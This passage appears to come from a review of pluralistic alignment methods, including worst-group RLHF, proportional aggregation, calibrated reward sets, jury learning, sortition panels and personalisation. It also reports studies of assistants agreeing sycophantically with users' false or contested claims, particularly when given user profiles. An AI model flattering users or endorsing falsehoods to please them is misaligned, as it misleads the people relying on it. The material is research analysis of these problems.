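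A developer can act on this by scoring each answer near the bottom of its range. With scores taken at the lowest 1% point, the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on 20.3% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model. A second version, which spreads probability over a fixed set of scores, reduced this to 13.4%. Without the cautious scoring, both versions did worse than the ordinary model, at 30.5% and 32.1%. Cautious scoring also reduced accuracy at recognising the more helpful answer by about two percentage points.

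Cautious scoring can also make an assistant evasive. Suppose endorsing the antibiotics plan has a mean score of 1, correcting it has a mean of 0.8, and both have a standard deviation of 1 because raters are divided. A reply that only suggests asking a pharmacist has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The 1st-percentile scores are about −1.3, −1.5 and −0.4, so cautious scoring favors the pharmacist reply even though it has the lowest mean. The method also doesn't distinguish a sincere minority from careless raters, since both widen the spread of scores.

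### Training for the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues give each group of raters its own reward model and train one assistant for whichever group is doing worst. The method needs to know which rater made each choice, but not the raters' demographics. The developer decides how many groups there will be and starts with a reward model for each. Every rater joins the group whose reward model best predicts their choices. Each reward model then retrains on its members' choices, and the two steps repeat until the groups settle. Training looks for the assistant that maximises

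(minimum over groups u of the average score from u) − κ × (distance from the base model)

The average covers the answers the assistant would write, and κ sets the size of the usual penalty for departing from the base model. The next table shows invented scores from an 80% majority and a 20% minority for three answers to the antibiotics prompt.

| Answer | Majority's score | Minority's score | Average for all raters | Lower of the two |
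|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Gentle correction | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Curt correction | 0 | 3 | 0.6 | 0 |

Training for the worst-off group instead of the highest average shifts the favoured response from the endorsement to the gentle correction. Each member of the majority then loses one point and each member of the minority gains two, so the average falls from 2.4 to 2.0.

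#### The impossibility argument

Chakraborty and colleagues justify the method with a theorem about single reward models. A reward model trained on everyone's choices learns an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by size. If 10% of raters pick the correction 90% of the time and the rest pick it 30% of the time, the model learns a rate of 36%, which is far from the minority's rate. The theorem compares the assistant a group gets with the one it would get if training used only its own ratings. The shortfall is at least a constant multiplied by ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the ratings and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, so the minimum shortfall is largest for small groups with unusual preferences.

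This result rules out less than the paper's label, "impossibility result," suggests. An assistant trained for the worst-off group is also a compromise, so it will fall short of what each group would have chosen alone. The case for the method is that it spreads the shortfall more evenly.

#### Measured gains

The main experiment used a model with 7 billion parameters and three pairs of groups with opposing preferences. GPT-4 simulated the raters. The table shows how often GPT-4 also judged each trained assistant better than the original model by each group's standards.

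| Pair of groups | One reward model, ten majority raters per minority rater | One reward model, equal groups | Trained for the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55.1% / 45.1% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 57.5% / 60.0% |
| Second | 54.0% / 46.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% |
| Third | 56.0% / 45.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

(The second figure in each cell is for the group in the minority when the numbers were unequal.)

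Compared with the lopsided pool, the minority gained 10 to 15 points and the majority lost nothing. But the group reward models were apparently trained on ratings from equal numbers of raters in each group, so the fairer comparison is with the middle column, where the second group gained eight points in one pair and two or three in the others. With 50 test prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points. The method also sorted every simulated rater into the right group by the fourth round. This would be much harder with real people, whose choices are less consistent than those of a model following a prompt.

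An earlier experiment with real people found no benefit from favouring the worst-off. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, asked small groups in the UK to write their opinions on questions like whether to lower speed limits. A language model drafted 16 statements the group might agree on, and a reward model predicted how much each member would agree with each one. The researchers could then pick the statement with the highest predicted average agreement or the one whose strongest dissenter was predicted to agree most. The choice of rule made no reliable difference to average or minimum agreement. But members were more likely to dissent when the model drafted a statement without seeing their opinions. The task differs from training an assistant, but the result suggests that including a minority's views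 may matter more than the rule for combining them.

#### Who defines the groups

Grouping raters by their choices avoids assuming that all women or all conservatives want the same thing. Many people don't fit their group's profile. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) analysed a survey of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative and found that 44.5% held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

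The developer still decides how many groups there are, and the prompts affect what separates them. If the responses in most comparisons differ in length, a two-group split will probably separate raters who prefer brief answers from those who prefer detailed ones. Raters who want firm corrections will be scattered across both groups, and neither group's reward model will represent them.

Other researchers define the groups in advance. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) builds a reward model for each country. It drops the comparisons on which a country's raters agree with a general reward model, so that training concentrates on what is distinctive about the country. It then gives less weight to the most unusual ratings among those that remain. Those ratings may come from a minority within the country, which the method would then represent less well.

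In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) also learned a separate reward for each type of preference. Overall accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Their controlled setting had no noise, so the gains would probably be smaller with real ratings.

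#### When the worst-off group wants flattery

Training for the worst-off group protects whoever is least satisfied, whatever the reason. Suppose 80% of raters give the correction 3 points and the endorsement 1, while the other 20% give the correction 0 and the endorsement 3. Training for the highest average would produce an assistant that always corrects the user. If we ignore the penalty for moving away from the base model, training for the worst-off group would produce one that endorses the antibiotics plan 60% of the time, which gives both groups an average of 1.8 points. The result would be the same even if only 1% of raters preferred the endorsement.

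It is also hard to say which group is worst off. Adding five points to both of the minority's scores would not change the choices that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. But the minority would no longer have the lowest score, and the assistant would go back to correcting everybody. Comparison data cannot determine a common scale for the groups, so the developer has to choose one.

### Giving each view a share

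A different aim is proportionality, meaning that a view held by 30% of raters should shape about 30% of the answers. Standard training falls far short of this. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that if 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% another, an assistant trained only to maximise its score will always give the first.

Their method estimates how many raters could have each answer as their favourite. An answer's worst result against any rival sets an upper limit, since everyone who ranks the answer first would vote for it in every contest. If ui is that limit for answer i, the assistant gives the answer with probability

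πi = ui / (u1 + u2 + … + uM)

where M is the number of answers. In the earlier example with 51 raters who ranked the endorsement first and 49 who ranked the gentle correction first, the limits are 0.51 for the endorsement, 0.49 for the gentle correction and 0 for the curt one. The assistant would endorse the plan 51% of the time and correct it gently 49% of the time. This matches the raters exactly, but it doesn't match answers to users. Somebody who wants the facts about antibiotics has a 51% chance of being told something false, and may get a different answer tomorrow.

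Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. For each film, they divided how often the method recommended it by the share of people who ranked it first, and they used the lowest ratio as the proportionality score. Standard training scored 0, and its recommendations beat a randomly chosen film 78% of the time. The most proportional version scored 0.49 and beat a random film 60% of the time. A group that misreported its preferences could raise its favourite film's chance of being recommended by an average of 6.1 percentage points under standard training, but by only 0.09 points under one of the more proportional versions.

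The trade-off was much milder with a small language model and choices simulated by GPT-4.1. In a test of writing style, proportionality was 0.50, compared with 0.38 under direct preference optimisation, and the win rate was less than a point lower. But the researchers prove that no method using pairwise data can guarantee a proportionality score above 2/M, where M is the number of answers. For 20 answers, that limit is 0.1.

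#### A calibrated set of reward models

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use several reward models and train an assistant on each. The set is calibrated if, for each pair of answers, the share of reward models that score an answer higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. If 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, three out of five equally weighted reward models would score A higher and two would score B higher. The method needs several ratings of each pair but no record of who gave them. It adds reward models one at a time, training each new one on the vote shares that the existing set gets most wrong.

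On four public datasets, sets of only two to four reward models matched the vote shares better than any single reward model that casts one vote per pair. This test is easier than it sounds, because a single model that must vote for A on a 60/40 pair has a squared error of 0.16, however good it is. An ordinary reward model can record the same split as a score gap, and the split disappears only when the developer trains the assistant to get high scores. A set preserves the minority's preference through this last step of training because each member leads to a different assistant.

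The members of the set don't correspond to real groups of people. If 40% of raters choose the correction on two different prompts, they could be the same people both times or mostly different ones, and the vote shares can't show which. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) studies how to choose a small representative set and proposes three separate requirements for it, which suggests that researchers haven't settled on one definition of fair representation.

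Each extra reward model or assistant adds another round of training, and the developer must decide who gets which assistant. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues suggest showing the user several answers, letting the user pick an assistant, or picking one at random in proportion to its weight. They keep the set of models small partly to avoid echo chambers, and prove that a developer can drop the reward models that disagree most with the population without losing much calibration. But on questions where 90% of raters share a misconception, this would remove the reward model that corrects them.

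### Choosing whose judgment counts

In all of these methods, an algorithm determines how much each view counts. A developer can instead make that choice openly. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system for classifying toxic comments in which the operator specifies a jury, such as six men and six women divided evenly among White, Hispanic, Black, and Asian American and Pacific Islander jurors. The system learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge a new comment. It draws raters who fit the specification, predicts their verdicts, repeats the draw many times and reports the typical result. It can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision.

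Eighteen moderators of online communities each designed a jury. Compared with the default rater pool of a large toxicity dataset, their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. That is a sizeable effect given that it required no new ratings, but it doesn't show that the new decisions were better.

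The jurors' votes are predictions, so the system can misrepresent the people it is meant to include. When Xu and colleagues compared several ways of predicting individual raters, jury learning was often among the second-best methods but did much worse on a large set of toxic comments. Only 40% of the raters in that test had also appeared in training, compared with 85% or more in the other datasets, which may partly explain the poor result. The method also gives the operator a great deal of power, because a company that wanted a flattering assistant could try different juries until one approved of flattery. The company would still leave a written specification that others could criticise.

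#### A panel drawn by lottery

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used sortition, the kind of lottery that selects citizens' assemblies, instead of leaving the choice of raters to the operator. They drew a panel of 145 from the 1,394 PRISM raters with usable ratings. The panel had to match the US population, within a set tolerance, on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the panel's choices alone and another on every rater's choices, weighted by the rater's chance of selection. An AI judge then compared the models' answers against rules that a different group of Americans had written.

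The panel's model won 61.8% of its comparisons with a model trained on all the raters equally, while the weighted model won only 52.0%. Better representation does not easily explain this difference, because Sana and colleagues prove that weighting everyone this way gives the average of the training objectives of all the panels the lottery could draw, so the two methods represent the population equally well. The 145 people may have been a lucky draw, or the panel's model may have benefited from seeing a tenth as many comparisons many more times. The researchers found the same order after shortening the panel model's training, which weakens the second explanation. The main comparison lacks the most useful control, a model trained on 145 raters picked purely at random. Only 56 of the panel's members were in the study's US sample, so the panel matched the country's demographics largely with people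 from elsewhere.

#### Public votes on the rules

The rules in that test came from Collective Constitutional AI, a project by Anthropic and outside researchers that asked the public to write principles for an assistant. According to Sana and colleagues, about 1,000 US adults took part, chosen to be broadly representative by age, gender, income and region. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned this input into a constitution and trained a model on it (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They selected statements by vote, then grouped and rewrote them by hand, so they had some influence over the final 75 clauses.

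*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the resulting model as performing as well as or better than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, but also notes that the process is a form of majority rule. If 30% of participants want an assistant to offer religious comfort to grieving users and 70% object, the principle fails, and the 30% are no better off than under majority voting on individual answers. *C3AI* (2025) adds that no one had yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

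Voting on rules has one advantage in limiting deference, because people judge a rule before they know whose mistake it will expose. Someone might support a principle against flattery but, after a quarrel with a friend, still choose the answer that takes their side. A developer could measure how often this happens by asking the same people to vote on the principle and then rate answers to their own prompts.

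### Adapting to each user

If users want different things, a developer can tailor answers to each of them, but training a separate reward model for every user would take far more ratings than most people would give. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes methods that learn a few scores from everyone's data, then estimate from a handful of choices how much weight a new user gives to each score. If a user repeatedly picks shorter answers, brevity gets more weight for that user. The model can then reflect a person's unusual tastes even if most raters don't share them.

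A simpler form of personalisation puts a description of the user, or records of earlier conversations, before each question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether this makes assistants more sycophantic. They wrote 3,298 messages for 953 invented users, each containing a claim that was false, contested or impossible to verify. Fourteen models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta answered the same messages with different material placed before them. The next table shows the average change in inappropriate agreement compared with answers given without added material.

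| Material placed before the message | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A paragraph describing the user | +6.97 |
| That paragraph, then a long conversation in keeping with it | +3.53 |
| That paragraph, then a long conversation about science and mathematics | +2.42 |
| A long conversation containing personal material, but no paragraph | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A long conversation about science and mathematics alone | −1.45 |

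A profile of a different user made little difference, so the models apparently used the matching profile to work out what the user would like to hear. All 14 models agreed inappropriately more often when given the matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. This range suggests that developers can use personal information without adding much sycophancy. The effect was almost identical for medium-stakes and high-stakes claims.

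The experiment used invented users and profiles written to be relevant, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use, where an assistant's memory may be sparse or outdated. It also doesn't show whether a profile increases agreement with true claims, because none of the claims tested was simply correct.

#### The conflict with minority preferences

Personalisation serves minorities best when they differ from the majority in taste. A user who prefers home remedies might like an assistant to suggest ginger tea for a cold before pharmacy medicine. But if that user decides that herbs can replace insulin, the same profile gives the assistant a reason to agree. The developer can't prevent the harmful agreement while keeping the helpful suggestions just by checking user satisfaction, because the user may be satisfied in both cases.

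Some users would get less deference. Suppose an assistant endorses mistaken claims 20% of the time for everyone. After it adapts, it endorses them 26% of the time for the 70% of users who like gentle answers and 6% of the time for the 30% who like blunt ones. The overall rate is still 20%, but the users who benefit are those who already wanted correction. In the Meta experiment, even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who showed little openness to disagreement, compared with 14.0% for the most open users.

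A profile can also lead an assistant to replace the user's views with a stereotype. Liu and colleagues asked seven older models to write statements for people described by a group and an opinion. When the opinion was typical of the person's political side, 92.5% of the statements supported it. When the opinion was unusual for that side, such as a liberal's support for more military spending, the share fell to 75.9%, and the models sometimes wrote the stereotypical view instead. A user with a minority opinion within their own group may therefore get an assistant that defers to a view they don't hold.

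Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out, or summarising them differently, when a question calls for factual correction. A developer could similarly let each user's choices affect the weights on tone, length and format, but keep the weight on accuracy the same for everyone. A user who likes reassurance would then get a kinder correction. It is uncertain how cleanly training can separate style from accuracy. In the warmth experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, training examples meant to change only the style of answers also made models less accurate.

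### A single standard for facts and safety

The argument for limiting all these methods is that some questions have answers that don't depend on who is asking. Antibiotics have no effect on a cold virus, whatever the user's country or politics. Taking them needlessly also affects other people, because it helps resistant bacteria spread. *Position* (2026), a paper subtitled "Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws", accepts that averaging everyone's preferences into one target is a mistake. But it argues that developers should first set a non-negotiable minimum standard and represent different values only above it. It acknowledges that this would rule out a vast number of preferences that people actually hold.

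A factual standard can protect minority judgments better than a proportional one. If 40 of 100 raters choose the correction because it is true, proportional training makes the assistant give the correction in 40% of its answers. Under a standard based on evidence, the assistant gives it every time, even if only one rater chose it.

The main objection to a written standard is that somebody has to write it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* cites the objection that developers present their own unrepresentative values as universal and impose them on a global audience. This applies less to factual questions than to moral ones, but it still applies. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. The few who blamed bacteria were right, and antibiotics now cure many ulcers. An assistant trained then to enforce the medical consensus would have told those few doctors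 they were wrong.

This is a good reason to keep the standard narrow. The Meta researchers' labels could supply a boundary, since they separate claims that evidence refutes from claims that are contested, based on religion or values, or impossible to check. A developer could require correction only for refuted claims and give users' preferences more weight elsewhere. But the labels come from a language model, and the full grading process disagreed with a panel of experts on about 7% of 99 test cases, so some users would be corrected when they were right. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues favour neutral answers on highly contested subjects, but they warn that an answer can seem neutral and still frame the question in a biased way.
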